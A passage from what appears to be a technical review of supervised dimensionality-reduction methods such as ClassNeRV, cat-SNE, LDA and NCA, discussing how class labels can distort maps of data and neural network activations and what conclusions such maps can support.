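### Stretching space where the class changes

A less abrupt method is to measure distance by how much the probable class changes along the way. Venna and colleagues use such a measure for supervised NeRV, a version of NeRV that differs only in the distances it takes as input. For two activations that are very close together, the squared distance is

$$d_L(x_1,x_2)^2 = (x_1-x_2)^T J(x_1)\,(x_1-x_2),$$

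$$J(x) = \sum_c p(c|x)\,\bigl(\nabla_x\log p(c|x)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_x\log p(c|x)\bigr)^T.$$

J is the Fisher information matrix, and p(c|x) is the estimated probability that an input with activation x belongs to class c. Up to a constant factor, this squared distance equals the KL divergence between the class probabilities at the two points. For points farther apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path between them, measured by adding up the small steps along it.

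The measure gives zero length to every direction in which the class probabilities don't change. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and with C classes J has a rank of at most C − 1. For ten classes and activations of 4,096 numbers, at least 4,087 independent directions therefore have zero length at any given point. Two activations that differ only in those directions are at distance zero. The remaining directions, at most nine, can vary from point to point, which lets the measure follow a curved boundary.

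With two classes, a step that changes the first class's probability p by a small amount dp has length $dp/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Suppose the log-odds of the first class, log(p/(1 − p)), increase steadily along one direction in the data. The table compares two points on opposite sides of the boundary with two points deep inside the second class.

| Probabilities of the first class | Difference in log-odds | New distance |
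|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.14 |

The pair inside the class is almost three times as far apart in the data but only a third as far apart by the new measure. In this example no two points can be farther apart than π, and points of opposite classes approach this limit when the estimates are nearly certain. Relative to the original distances, the measure therefore creates false neighbours by bringing together points of the same class whose estimates are nearly certain, and missed neighbours by separating nearby points at the boundary. Adjusting tau can't prevent these errors, because NeRV's two penalties are now based on the new distances.

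Even so, the measure preserves more of the data's arrangement than a fixed shift does. If one class lies between two groups of another, a path through the middle is long, so the outer groups stay apart even though they share a label. Venna and colleagues point out that two points can be close only if a path between them has small distances along its whole length, so the labels can't simply override the arrangement of the data. In practice they use straight lines divided into ten pieces, which worked about as well as searching for the shortest path.

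The result also depends on the estimate of p(c|x). Venna and colleagues obtain it from a mixture of Gaussians of equal width, each with its own class proportions, and choose the number and width of the Gaussians by how well the model predicts held-out labels. This guards against fitting random labels, since constant probabilities would predict random labels best. The model also gives estimates for unlabeled points, so supervised NeRV can place them directly. *Supervised dimension reduction mappings*, by Bunte, Biehl and Hammer, uses labels to determine a set of local linear maps, then uses the t-SNE cost function to combine them into a mapping that also applies to new points.

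### Narrower neighbourhoods near a boundary

Labels can also influence a map without changing any distance. de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, in *Class-aware t-SNE*, replace the perplexity of t-SNE with a condition on the classes and call the method cat-SNE. For each point i, they add up the neighbour probabilities that go to its own class $c_i$ and require the sum to exceed a threshold θ between 0.5 and 1:

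$$t_i = \sum_{j\ne i:\,c_j=c_i} p_{j|i} > \theta$$

cat-SNE then uses the widest Gaussian curve that satisfies the condition. If no width does, as can happen to a point surrounded by another class, it uses the width that makes $t_i$ as large as possible.

If a point has two neighbours of its own class at distance 1 and two of another class at distance 3, the width can be up to about 1.35 with θ = 0.9. If the other class is at distance 1.5, the width has to shrink to about 0.53. In both cases, the two points of the other class share a tenth of the probability. Neighbourhoods are therefore narrow near a boundary between classes, and t-SNE's forces stretch the region. The wider neighbourhoods inside a class give many points similar probabilities, which draws the class together.

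Unlike a distance shift, cat-SNE never ranks a close outsider behind a more distant member of a point's own class, because the closer of two points has the higher neighbour probability at any width. But the map can still place the outsider far away if its probability becomes too small to hold the pair together. De Bodt and colleagues found that, within classes, cat-SNE preserves small neighbourhoods slightly less well than t-SNE.

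The k-NN gain measures the effect on the classes. It is the share of same-class points among a point's k nearest neighbours on the map minus the share among its k nearest neighbours in the data. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over all k with more weight on small k. For t-SNE, it shows the best result from four perplexities.

| Data | t-SNE | cat-SNE, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
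| Points on a sphere | −0.4 | 5.5 |
| COIL-20 objects | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| MNIST digits | 6.6 | 9.5 |

De Bodt and colleagues treat a positive gain as a success because it makes k-NN classification on the map more accurate, but for someone studying the data, it measures error. Each point has k neighbours in the data and k on the map, so any additional same-class point among those on the map must be a false neighbour. On the digits, even t-SNE makes the classes look purer than they are, and using the labels increases the exaggeration by almost half. On a separate score for how well the map keeps neighbours (100 is perfect, 0 is random), cat-SNE at θ = 0.9 was 2 to 7 points below the best t-SNE map on all three data sets.

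Reddy tries to limit this damage with a version of t-SNE that uses both the classes and the natural clusters in the data. It applies only light supervision to the classes, depending on their original distribution, and adds supervision to preserve the clusters. He reports that the method keeps the original relationships better than existing supervised methods and reveals subgroups within classes.

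### Writing labels into the objective

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the oldest of the methods that optimise class separation directly. It looks for a matrix W that projects the data to a few dimensions and solves

$$\max_W \operatorname{tr}(W^T S_b W) \quad\text{subject to}\quad W^T S_W W = I.$$

$S_b$ measures the spread of the class averages, and $S_W$ measures the spread of points around their own class average. LDA thus picks directions in which the classes differ a lot compared with their internal spread. As with the Fisher measure, at most C − 1 directions are useful, but here they are the same everywhere. Points that differ only in the discarded directions land on top of each other and become false neighbours, whether or not they share a class. LDA can also produce missed neighbours. The condition on $S_W$ fixes the within-class spread on the map, pooled over all classes,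 so if a direction has very little within-class spread in the data, LDA can stretch it enough to separate close points.

Neighbourhood component analysis (NCA) also learns a linear projection, A, but aims for accurate k-NN classification. A count of correct votes changes in jumps, so NCA maximises a smooth substitute that uses the neighbour probabilities of SNE:

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i:\,c_j=c_i}\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert Ax_i-Ax_j\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert Ax_i-Ax_k\rVert^2\right)}$$

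The inner sum is the same quantity that cat-SNE compares with θ, except that NCA computes it from positions on the map. A point scores well once most of its neighbours share its class, so unlike LDA, NCA does not push a scattered class to gather around one centre. The score also does not depend on which members of the class those neighbours are, so the objective permits false neighbours within classes, and it rewards missed neighbours between classes.

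Ghosh and Kirby (2020), in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction and Visualization using Centroid-Encoder*, train a neural network with a narrow middle layer of two or three units, whose outputs serve as the map. An ordinary autoencoder of this shape learns to reproduce its input. Theirs learns to output the average of the input's class instead, with the cost

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j}\sum_{i\in I_j}\lVert c_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

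where $I_j$ lists the members of class j, $c_j$ is their average, and f is the whole network. The cost is lowest when the network discards all differences within a class, so false neighbours are likely there. Between classes, some of the original geometry can survive, because classes with similar averages have similar targets. Neighbours on either side of a boundary still have different targets, and the network tries to separate them.

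Multiple relational embedding, an extension of SNE, adds up several KL divergences, typically one for neighbourhoods in the data and others for neighbourhoods based on the labels. The data's neighbourhoods limit how much the labels can change the map, so the map is a compromise between the two.

Contrastive methods can go further. They pull chosen pairs of points together and push other pairs apart. In *Supervised Stochastic Neighbor Embedding Using Contrastive Learning*, Zhang (2023) extends this form of SNE to labelled data, so that clusters of one class come together and clusters of different classes move apart. With $w_{ij}$ for closeness on the map, the main term of the loss is

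$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in N_i}w_{ik}},$$

where B is a batch of points, $P_i$ contains the points to pull towards i, and $N_i$ those to push away. If the classes alone decide which points belong to $P_i$ and $N_i$, the activations don't appear in this term at all. A program that can move every point freely would then produce the same kind of map from any data with the same labels. All neighbour relations on it would be accidental except for class membership. A network that computes the positions from the activations is more constrained, because it has to place similar inputs at similar positions unless it learns a very steep function. Zhang's preprint contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much of the original neighbourhoods remains in practice.

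### Random labels in 4,096 dimensions

Unlike these flexible methods, a linear projection can't cut or bend the data. But it can still separate any classes, including random ones, if there are fewer points than dimensions.

Suppose three points in a plane form a triangle, and someone labels two of them green and the third pink. Projecting the points along the side that joins the green ones puts both green points on the same spot and the pink one somewhere else. This works whichever two points are green.

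Now take 200 inputs with activations of 4,096 numbers each. Assume the activations are in general position, which here means that none of them lies in the flat subspace through the others. Choose any 200 target positions $t_i$ on a two-dimensional map and look for a matrix W and a shift b that satisfy

$$Wx_i + b = t_i \qquad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,200.$$

For each map coordinate there are 200 equations and 4,097 unknowns. Because the inputs are in general position, the equations are consistent and have infinitely many solutions. A linear projection can therefore send all inputs of each class to a single point, even if the labels are random. Statisticians call this data piling.

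A held-out input exposes the trick. Suppose the activations are pure Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension, and the labels −1 and 1 are random. Among the projections onto a line that place all 200 training inputs exactly at their labels, take the one with the shortest weight vector w. For n points in D dimensions, its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{n}{D-n-1} = \frac{200}{3895} \approx 0.051.$$

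The training inputs all sit exactly at −1 or 1. A new activation x is placed at w·x, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.23, so new inputs of both classes form a single cluster around 0. Few if any will reach −1 or 1, which are more than four standard deviations away.

For classes that only have to lie on opposite sides of a line or plane, the limit is higher. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, the share of all two-class labellings of n points in general position that a flat boundary in D dimensions can separate is

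$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{D}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The share of labellings of n points that a linear boundary can separate in D dimensions is 1 as long as n is at most D + 1, and exactly one half at n = 2(D + 1). With 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate every labelling of 4,097 activations and half of all labellings of 8,194. If the activations are first reduced to 50 dimensions without using the labels, the share for 200 points falls from 1 to below one in a trillion, so a clean linear separation would be very unlikely to arise from random labels.

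De Ridder and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern. One of their data sets has 1,004 images of paper, each described by 857 numbers. They trained on 80% of the images, or about 803, so LDA had fewer training points than dimensions. After LDA, a k-NN classifier mislabelled 26.7% of the held-out images, compared with 0.2% on the original numbers and 0.1% after PCA, which doesn't use the labels. They don't investigate the cause, and numerical problems could have contributed, because $S_W$ has no inverse here.

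At α = 1, supervised LLE maps each class to a single point whatever the labels are, because it only considers neighbours within the class. This happens even when the data have few dimensions. Pillati and Viroli nevertheless base a classification rule on supervised LLE for data with many more variables than samples. The separation of the training samples can't show whether such a rule works, so evidence for it has to come from samples that weren't used in the fitting.

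### When the goal is classification

Many of these distortions don't matter for predicting the labels of new inputs. The order of the points within a class doesn't affect the prediction, and a neighbour from another class is likely to cause mistakes. The map can therefore lose the order within classes and separate neighbours from different classes to make the boundary clearer, provided that it also works on inputs whose labels weren't used to make it.

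In *Classification of handwritten digits using supervised locally linear embedding algorithm*, Kouropteva, Okun and Pietikäinen (2003) used labels to reduce 60,000 MNIST training images to nine dimensions, where each digit became a single point. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on those ten points. They then placed each test image as a combination of its nearest training images, without using its label. The classifier was right for 97.06% of 10,000 test images, compared with 98.05% when it used the original pixels, but it needed only 10 reference points instead of 7,749. It also mistook 4.4% of the 8s and 3.2% of the 9s for 1s, compared with 0% and 0.4% on the original pixels, and this confusion was not visible in the collapsed map.

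In other cases, supervision improved the predictions. On 15 data sets, De Ridder and colleagues found that supervised LLE usually led to better classification than the other projections. For small patches of regular textures, it reduced the error of a k-NN classifier from 13.8% on the original data to 7.5%, and for sonar signals from 18.5% to 11.7%. It brought no benefit over the original data when there were few dimensions. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported results for the settings that performed best on the test data, as many of the data sets were too small to set aside a separate sample.

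Venna and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on the four labelled data sets from their earlier tests. They gave each of six supervised methods the positions of the test points but not their labels, and chose the settings using only the training data. Supervised NeRV had significantly lower classification error than all the others on the letters and on TIMIT speech, and was about as good as the best rival on the phonemes and satellite images. Multiple relational embedding was clearly the worst method overall. They used classification error because the methods define similarity in different ways, and call it an indirect measure. They also acknowledge that supervised maps preserve differences between classes but lose detail within them.

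Ghosh and Kirby give another reason to use labels. Classes that overlap in a PCA projection may still be separable in more dimensions, and a supervised map can reveal this by finding a view in which held-out points separate by class. This shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the classes apart, but not that the classes form separate clusters. The information may lie in a few directions that contribute little to the distances between activations, so a point's nearest neighbours may still come from several classes.

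## Can labels guide a map without inventing separation?

Many supervised projections change the distances between points before they draw the map. Lespinats, Meyer-Baese and Aupetit (2012), in *A new supervised non-linear mapping*, proposed ClassiMap, which keeps the original distances. Since a two-dimensional map usually has to contain errors, ClassiMap uses the labels only to influence where they fall. It pushes missed neighbours to the boundaries between classes and false neighbours inside the classes.

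Lespinats and Aupetit (2013), in *ClassiMap*, wanted a map that people could use to check labels, for example by looking for mislabelled points or points near a boundary. Maps made without labels may overlap classes that are separate in the data, and supervised maps may separate classes that overlap in the data.

Suppose two points are $d$ apart in the data and $\hat d$ apart on the map. ClassiMap multiplies the difference by a weight that depends on their labels:

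$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} |d-\hat d|\;F(d) & \text{same class}\\ |d-\hat d|\;F(\hat d) & \text{different classes}\end{cases}$$

F falls from 1 towards 0 as distance grows. Within a class, pairs that are close in the data therefore matter most, as in Sammon's mapping, an older method that tends to produce false neighbours. Between classes, pairs that are close on the map matter most, as in CCA, which tends to tear. If F is 0.9 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 5, the penalties are as follows.

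| Error | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed neighbour (1 apart in the data, 5 on the map) | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| False neighbour (5 apart in the data, 1 on the map) | 0.4 | 3.6 |

ClassiMap's loss is zero for any map that reproduces every distance, whatever the labels are. So if the data can be drawn in the plane without distortion, the labels don't pull any points away from their correct positions.

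### From NeRV to ClassNeRV

ClassiMap is designed to match the distances themselves, which is difficult in high dimensions, where they are often nearly equal. Colange and colleagues therefore developed ClassNeRV, which applies the same idea to NeRV. NeRV's neighbour probabilities don't change when every squared distance grows by the same amount. One of the three clusters in their artificial data set is half blue and half orange, with a flat boundary between the colours. t-SNE overlaps the two colours and supervised UMAP splits the cluster in two, but ClassNeRV keeps it in one piece with the colours side by side.

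For each point i, NeRV adds up a penalty over all other points j and uses tau to balance missed against false neighbours. ClassNeRV divides the other points into those that share i's class, $S_i$, and those that don't, $O_i$, and gives each group its own tau:

$$E = \sum_i\Bigl[\sum_{j\in S_i}\bigl(\tau_{\text{in}}D(p_{j|i},q_{j|i}) + (1-\tau_{\text{in}})D(q_{j|i},p_{j|i})\bigr) + \sum_{j\in O_i}\bigl(\tau_{\text{out}}D(p_{j|i},q_{j|i}) + (1-\tau_{\text{out}})D(q_{j|i},p_{j|i})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

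$$D(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + b - a$$

The first part of D is the usual KL term. The extra b − a turns it into a Bregman divergence, a type of measure that also works for quantities that don't sum to 1. ClassNeRV needs this because the probabilities within one group sum to less than 1, so the KL term alone can be negative. D is zero when a and b are equal and positive otherwise.

Without the correction, the method could reward false separation. Suppose ten classes are mixed at random, so that a tenth of each point's neighbour probability goes to its own class. Now imagine a map that shows each class as a separate copy of the data, on which every point keeps the neighbours from its own class and loses all the others. With $\tau_{\text{in}} = 1$, $\tau_{\text{out}} = 0$ and plain KL terms, this map would cost 0.1 log 0.1, or −0.23, per point. That is less than the cost of a perfect map, which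 is 0. With the Bregman terms it costs 1.57. In general, if a share s of a point's neighbour probability goes to its own class, separating the classes in this way costs

$$s\log s + 2(1-s).$$

At s = 0.9 this is only 0.11. ClassNeRV therefore incurs a large penalty for separating thoroughly mixed classes but a small one for widening the gap between classes that barely overlap.

If the two taus are equal, ClassNeRV reduces to NeRV, because p and q each sum to 1 over all the points and the extra terms cancel. Colange and colleagues describe the two settings by their average and half their difference:

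$$\tau^* = \frac{\tau_{\text{in}}+\tau_{\text{out}}}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\tau_{\text{in}}-\tau_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

The average of $\tau_{\text{in}}$ and $\tau_{\text{out}}$ has the same role as $\tau$ in NeRV, and ε is the level of supervision. At ε = 0 the labels have no effect. The maximum is ε = 0.5, which requires $\tau_{\text{in}} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{out}} = 0$. The example in *ClassNeRV* (2020), the code published by the French research organisation CEA, uses these values.

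The earlier example of a point with neighbour probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 shows what full supervision does. Map A loses the second neighbour, and map B brings in the third point as a false neighbour. The table gives the penalty for each map by the class of the point it misplaces, when the other two points share the central point's class.

| Map | Misplaced point in the same class | Misplaced point in another class |
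|---|---|---|
| A (missed neighbour) | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| B (false neighbour) | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Labels can change which map has the lower loss under ClassNeRV. If all the points share a class, map B has the lower loss. If the second and third points both belong to another class, map A, which misses a true neighbour, has the lower loss (0.55 against 0.69). Under NeRV with a tau of 0.5, map B has the lower loss in both cases.

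ClassNeRV still penalizes the two kinds of error it tolerates. Losing a neighbour from another class adds a penalty of up to that neighbour's p, and a false neighbour from the same class adds a penalty of up to its q. The penalties for the errors it tries to avoid, missed neighbours within classes and false neighbours between them, have no upper limit.

### Scores that take account of class

To measure whether the errors fall in the intended places, Colange and colleagues restrict trustworthiness to false neighbours from other classes and continuity to missed neighbours from the same class. In the notation of the first section, where $U_k(i)$ and $V_k(i)$ are the false and missed neighbours of point i, the scores are

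$$T_{\text{out}}(k) = 1-\frac{1}{Z(k)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_k(i)\cap O_i}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr)$$

$$C_{\text{in}}(k) = 1-\frac{1}{Z(k)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in V_k(i)\cap S_i}\bigl(\hat r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

The normaliser is unchanged, so these scores are never lower than ordinary trustworthiness and continuity.

When the circle of six points, A to F, was cut between F and A and laid out as a line, the map had a trustworthiness of 0.93 and a continuity of 0.80. If A, B and C form one class and D, E and F the other, the cut runs between the classes and both class-aware scores are 1. If F, A and B form one class and C, D and E the other, the cut runs through a class, so all the errors count and the class-aware scores are also 0.93 and 0.80. ClassNeRV searches for a map whose cuts run between classes.

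High class-aware scores don't rule out over-separation, because neither score counts missed neighbours between classes. If a map shrinks every class to a tight, isolated cluster, all of a point's map neighbours share its label as long as k is smaller than the class. $T_{\text{out}}$ is then exactly 1, however much the classes overlap in the data. $C_{\text{in}}$ also stays high if the classes are small compared with the whole data set, because the other members of a point's class all rank among its nearest points on the map. Ordinary trustworthiness and continuity are therefore still needed, and Colange and colleagues report all four measures.

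### The globe

Colange and colleagues compared ClassNeRV with five unsupervised methods (PCA, Isomap, UMAP, t-SNE and NeRV) and four supervised ones (NCA, supervised Isomap, ClassiMap and supervised UMAP). They used default settings for the standard programs, except that t-SNE started from a PCA layout.

The first data set, Globe, has 512 random points on a sphere, with the northern and southern hemispheres as the two classes. A sphere can't be flattened without errors, and the classes touch all along the equator, so a gap between them on the map would be false. The table shows how the map changes with the two taus.

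| τ within classes | τ between classes | ε | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Torn along a meridian and unfolded |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A mixture of missed and false neighbours |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Squashed, with the hemispheres on top of each other |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Hemispheres less torn than in the first map |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Hemispheres overlap less than in the squashed map |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Least overlap between classes and least tearing within them |

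According to Colange and colleagues, the three supervised maps in the table and the maps from NCA and ClassiMap keep the hemispheres adjacent but separable by a straight line. Supervised UMAP pulls them apart, and supervised Isomap makes them overlap.

Fully supervised ClassNeRV was about as good as t-SNE and UMAP on ordinary trustworthiness and continuity, and better on the class-aware scores. It beat NCA, ClassiMap and supervised Isomap on both kinds of score. Supervised UMAP scored similarly on the ordinary measures for small neighbourhoods but worse for large ones, because of the false gap.

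In the supplement, Colange and colleagues removed the four parts of the cost one at a time, starting from equal weights.

| Penalty removed | Effect on the globe |
|---|---|
| Missed neighbours within classes | One hemisphere tears |
| False neighbours within classes | The hemispheres collapse |
| Missed neighbours between classes | The hemispheres separate along the equator |
| False neighbours between classes | The hemispheres land on top of each other |

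Each part matches the theory's prediction, but the third row also points to a weakness. Full supervision also sets the weight on missed neighbours between classes to zero, so only the limited penalty described above discourages a false gap at the equator. The hemispheres may be adjacent on the fully supervised map, but full supervision offers little general protection against over-separation.

If two classes touch or overlap on a ClassNeRV map, they are probably close in the data too, because the method strongly penalises false neighbours between classes. A gap between classes is much weaker evidence that they are separate in the data, because the method is designed to put unavoidable tears at class boundaries. Within a class, points that are close on the map may be far apart in the data.

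### Spoken letters

The second data set, Isolet 5, has 1,559 recordings of people saying the letters of the English alphabet, each described by 617 numbers. The 26 letters are the classes, and some of them overlap. Colange and colleagues labelled each recording by a majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours in the original data. This labelled only 45% of the Vs correctly, while 22% came out as B and 20% as D. It also labelled 23% of the Ss as F. Most of the errors were within groups of similar-sounding letters, such as B, D, E, G, P, T and V, or C and Z.

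The same vote on each map gave the following 10-NN accuracies.

| Data or map | 10-NN accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original data | 83.3% |
| NeRV | 71.0% |
| NCA | 83.3% |
| ClassNeRV | 91.9% |
| ClassiMap | 96.8% |
| Supervised UMAP | 99.4% |
| Supervised Isomap | 100% |

Supervised Isomap reaches 100% accuracy by separating letters that overlap in the data. Its map therefore hides the fact that these 617 numbers don't distinguish B from V very well, so accuracy isn't a good measure of the map's quality.

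Higher accuracy in the map than in the data is a sign of over-separation, as is a positive k-NN gain. Except when a tie is broken at random, a map can correct a wrong vote only by replacing some of the recording's true neighbours with false ones. The vote among the original neighbours is wrong for about 260 recordings, while the vote in the supervised UMAP map is wrong for only about 9.

The labels also make ClassNeRV's map separate the letters more than the data do. The map leaves about 126 wrong votes, so its accuracy is 8.6 points above that of the original data, about half the excess of supervised UMAP or Isomap. NeRV's map instead adds overlap that the data don't have.

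The NCA map has exactly the same accuracy as the original data, but it overlaps Q with V and J with P, two pairs that the vote in the original data never confuses. Some recordings have gained a correct vote and as many others have lost one. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that a map has kept the right neighbours.

The other scores support ClassNeRV more clearly. It kept neighbourhoods about as well as NeRV and UMAP, slightly less well than t-SNE, and much better than the other supervised methods. NCA produced more false neighbours, while supervised Isomap and supervised UMAP produced more missed ones. ClassNeRV placed the letters within each of the groups FS, CZ, MN and BDEGPTV next to each other and kept most other letters apart. Colange and colleagues suggest that a specialist could learn from this map that the recordings group mainly by vowel sound and secondarily by consonant.

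On Isolet, the class-aware scores distinguished the methods less clearly. All the supervised methods except NCA scored similarly well, including the two that over-separated the letters, as expected from scores that ignore missed neighbours between classes.

Lespinats, Aupetit and Meyer-Baese (2015), in *ClassiMap*, argued that classification accuracy is relevant only when the aim is prediction. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Classes are Not Clusters*, extended the objection to other scores that are higher when a map shows classes as compact, separate clusters. Using these scores assumes that the classes form such clusters in the original data, but a class may consist of several clusters or share a cluster with other classes.

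Even for prediction, accuracy on the points used to make the map can be misleading, because the classes may be less well separated on new points. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) gives an example with 784-dimensional data. Reducing the data to two dimensions with supervised UMAP lowered the misclassification rate from 8.0% to 1.8% on the training data but raised it from 14.6% to 16.2% on test data.

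### Digits with random labels

In the third experiment, Colange and colleagues used 3,823 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. They made one set of maps with the true labels and another with random ones. The random labels are unrelated to the images, so any separation between the randomly labeled classes on a map must come from the method.

ClassNeRV separated the digits better than NeRV when given the true labels, but its map showed no obvious separation when the labels were random. The supplement confirms this with the k-NN gain, the measure used for cat-SNE in the previous section. This gain was close to zero for ClassNeRV with random labels, whereas the other supervised methods made the random classes look purer than they were. ClassNeRV also preserved neighbourhoods better than these methods, by a wider margin with random labels than with true ones.

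This is the strongest evidence that ClassNeRV doesn't simply impose the labels on the map. It is also consistent with the large penalty calculated earlier for separating classes that are mixed at random. But the test used labels unrelated to the data. On Isolet, where the labels are informative but the classes overlap, ClassNeRV exaggerated the separation. A researcher studying a network is more likely to face a case like Isolet, because labels usually have some connection to the activations.

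### Objections and later work

The four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the paper by Colange and colleagues had mixed opinions. One called Globe a toy example and doubted that Isolet was enough for a proper comparison. Another considered the data sets too simple and the method too small an advance on NeRV. A third thought the method looked much like ClassiMap and asked for a test in which classes and neighbourhoods conflict.

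Colange and colleagues added the digits and the ablation in response to the reviews. The random labels provide the kind of conflict that the third reviewer wanted. The second reviewer had also disputed that ClassNeRV reduces to NeRV when the two taus are equal, because ClassNeRV uses Bregman terms, and the supplement now contains the proof. The second reviewer raised their score slightly, and the third did not change theirs.

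The objection that ClassNeRV is a small step from NeRV is accurate, since the method changes only the weights of the existing penalties and adds the correction that makes this possible. The small change also makes the method easy to analyse. Colange and colleagues expected NeRV's probabilities to work better in high dimensions than ClassiMap's approach, and ClassNeRV did preserve neighbourhoods better than ClassiMap on Isolet. The comparison isn't quite equal, because they ran ClassiMap with a neighbourhood size of 5 and ClassNeRV with a perplexity of 30.

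The abstract says that ClassNeRV outperforms nine alternatives, which is true only if methods are judged on preserving both neighbourhoods and classes. The supplement is more precise, describing ClassNeRV as about equal to the best unsupervised methods at preserving neighbourhoods and to the best supervised methods at preserving classes. Repeating the random methods 30 times didn't change this result.

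The published program is slow on large datasets because it compares every point with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the number of points, N. A map of 20,000 activations would take roughly 165 times as much computation per step as the map of 1,559 recordings. Colange and colleagues say that the tree-based shortcuts available for similar methods could reduce the growth to N log N, but their program doesn't use them.

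Some of the same researchers later extended the method to soft labels, which divide a point's membership among several classes. In the version that Mustatea, Aupetit and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised dimensionality reduction technique accounting for soft classes*, call SoftClassNeRV, each pair of points has its own tau. With $\omega_{ic}$ for the membership of point i in class c, it depends on how similar the two memberships are:

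$$\lambda_{ij} = 1-\frac12\sum_c|\omega_{ic}-\omega_{jc}|$$

Suppose a classifier gives one input a 60% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog, and gives another the reverse. With hard labels, one is a cat and the other a dog, so fully supervised ClassNeRV uses a tau of 0 for the pair and readily puts a tear between them. SoftClassNeRV at full supervision uses 0.8, so it strongly favors keeping them together.

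Mustatea and colleagues tested this on two artificial data sets. One was a sphere of 500 points whose two classes have a sharp boundary on one side and a gradual transition on the other. ClassNeRV tore the gradual side unnecessarily, while SoftClassNeRV tore only the sharp side. The researchers judged the maps by eye and left quantitative tests on real data to future work.

*Class-constrained t-SNE* (Meng, van den Elzen and colleagues, 2023) also uses class probabilities, but puts them in a separate term of the objective function. The probabilities can therefore move points even where the data alone would fit in the plane, an effect that ClassiMap and ClassNeRV are designed to avoid. A slider sets the balance between the data and the probabilities, and the map shows a landmark for each class. The method is meant for checking classifier results, where a user may want to see both kinds of information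 at once.

No independent test of ClassNeRV has turned up so far, nor has any test on neural network activations, though either may exist. The review by de Bodt and colleagues warns that class separation and faithful structure may conflict when the labels don't account for the main structure in the data, but its section on supervised methods mentions neither ClassiMap nor ClassNeRV. The closest available evidence comes from Isolet, which has 617 numbers per recording, while a language model's activation may have several thousand. Anyone who uses ClassNeRV on activations should therefore repeat the random-label experiment on their own data and compare the map's k-NN accuracy with that of the original activations.

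## Which conclusions about a network do these distortions undermine?

Readers of activation maps commonly draw five conclusions: that a network represents a concept, that it works in distinct modes, that two of its features are related, that no input is unusual, and that activations follow a path of a certain shape. False or missed neighbours can mislead them in each case. The first conclusion can also fail when the map is accurate, because training on labels can separate the activations themselves.

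### "The classes separate, so the network represents the concept"

In *Uncertainty-Aware Semi-Supervised Framework with Supervised Contrastive Learning for Sugarcane Leaf Disease Detection*, Dangi, Teja and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise leaf diseases in photographs, only some of which were labelled. For a data set of 2,521 images in five classes, they compared a t-SNE map made before training with maps made after training with 10% to 50% of the images labelled. The clusters became more compact and better separated as the share of labelled images rose, which the researchers interpreted as more powerful feature learning.

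The separation is probably real, since the training objective rewards it. The objective includes a contrastive loss like the one described for supervised projections, but this one moves the activations instead of points on a map. Graf and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for balanced classes, this kind of loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same activation and the classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex. That solution depends only on the images' labels, not their appearance.

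Papyan, Han and Donoho described a similar effect of ordinary classification training in 2020 and called it neural collapse. If training continues long after a network classifies all its training inputs correctly, the activations in its last hidden layer converge towards their class averages, and the averages move towards the corners of a regular simplex. With five classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/4. A t-SNE map showing five isolated dots would then be correct, with no true neighbours missing.

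But training inputs can collapse into clusters even when their labels don't reflect a meaningful concept. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that image networks can learn completely random labels with no training errors, although they then do no better than chance on new images. The classes in such a network are linearly separable in the last hidden layer, and further training can pull each class into a tight cluster. A map of the training inputs alone therefore can't distinguish a learned concept from memorised labels.

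The sugarcane maps may have this problem. As the share of labels rises from 10% to 50%, the contrastive loss acts directly on five times as many images. If the maps include those images, the clusters would tighten even without the network learning anything more about new leaves. In discussing the maps, Dangi and colleagues don't specify whether the points are training or test images. The network's accuracy on a separate test set is better evidence. It was already 94.8% with 10% of the labels, when clusters were only beginning to form on the map, and it rose to 97.8% with 50%. The network does recognise the diseases, but the maps exaggerate how much it gained from extra labels.

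In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ahmed, Raza and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect fraudulent job advertisements, using a loss that pulls the most distant members of each class towards its centre and pushes the nearest outsiders away. They then plotted the network's 16-dimensional activations with t-SNE and UMAP "to prove the effectiveness and authority" of the loss. The plots can show that the loss separated the classes as intended, but not that this separation helps the network detect fraud.

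The paper's own comparison of training methods suggests that the new loss doesn't help much. Over five runs of each method, the new loss had an average F1 score for frauds (which combines precision and recall) of 0.971, compared with 0.981 for ordinary training on similarly rebalanced data. One poor run accounts for most of the difference, and the two methods were about equal in the other four.

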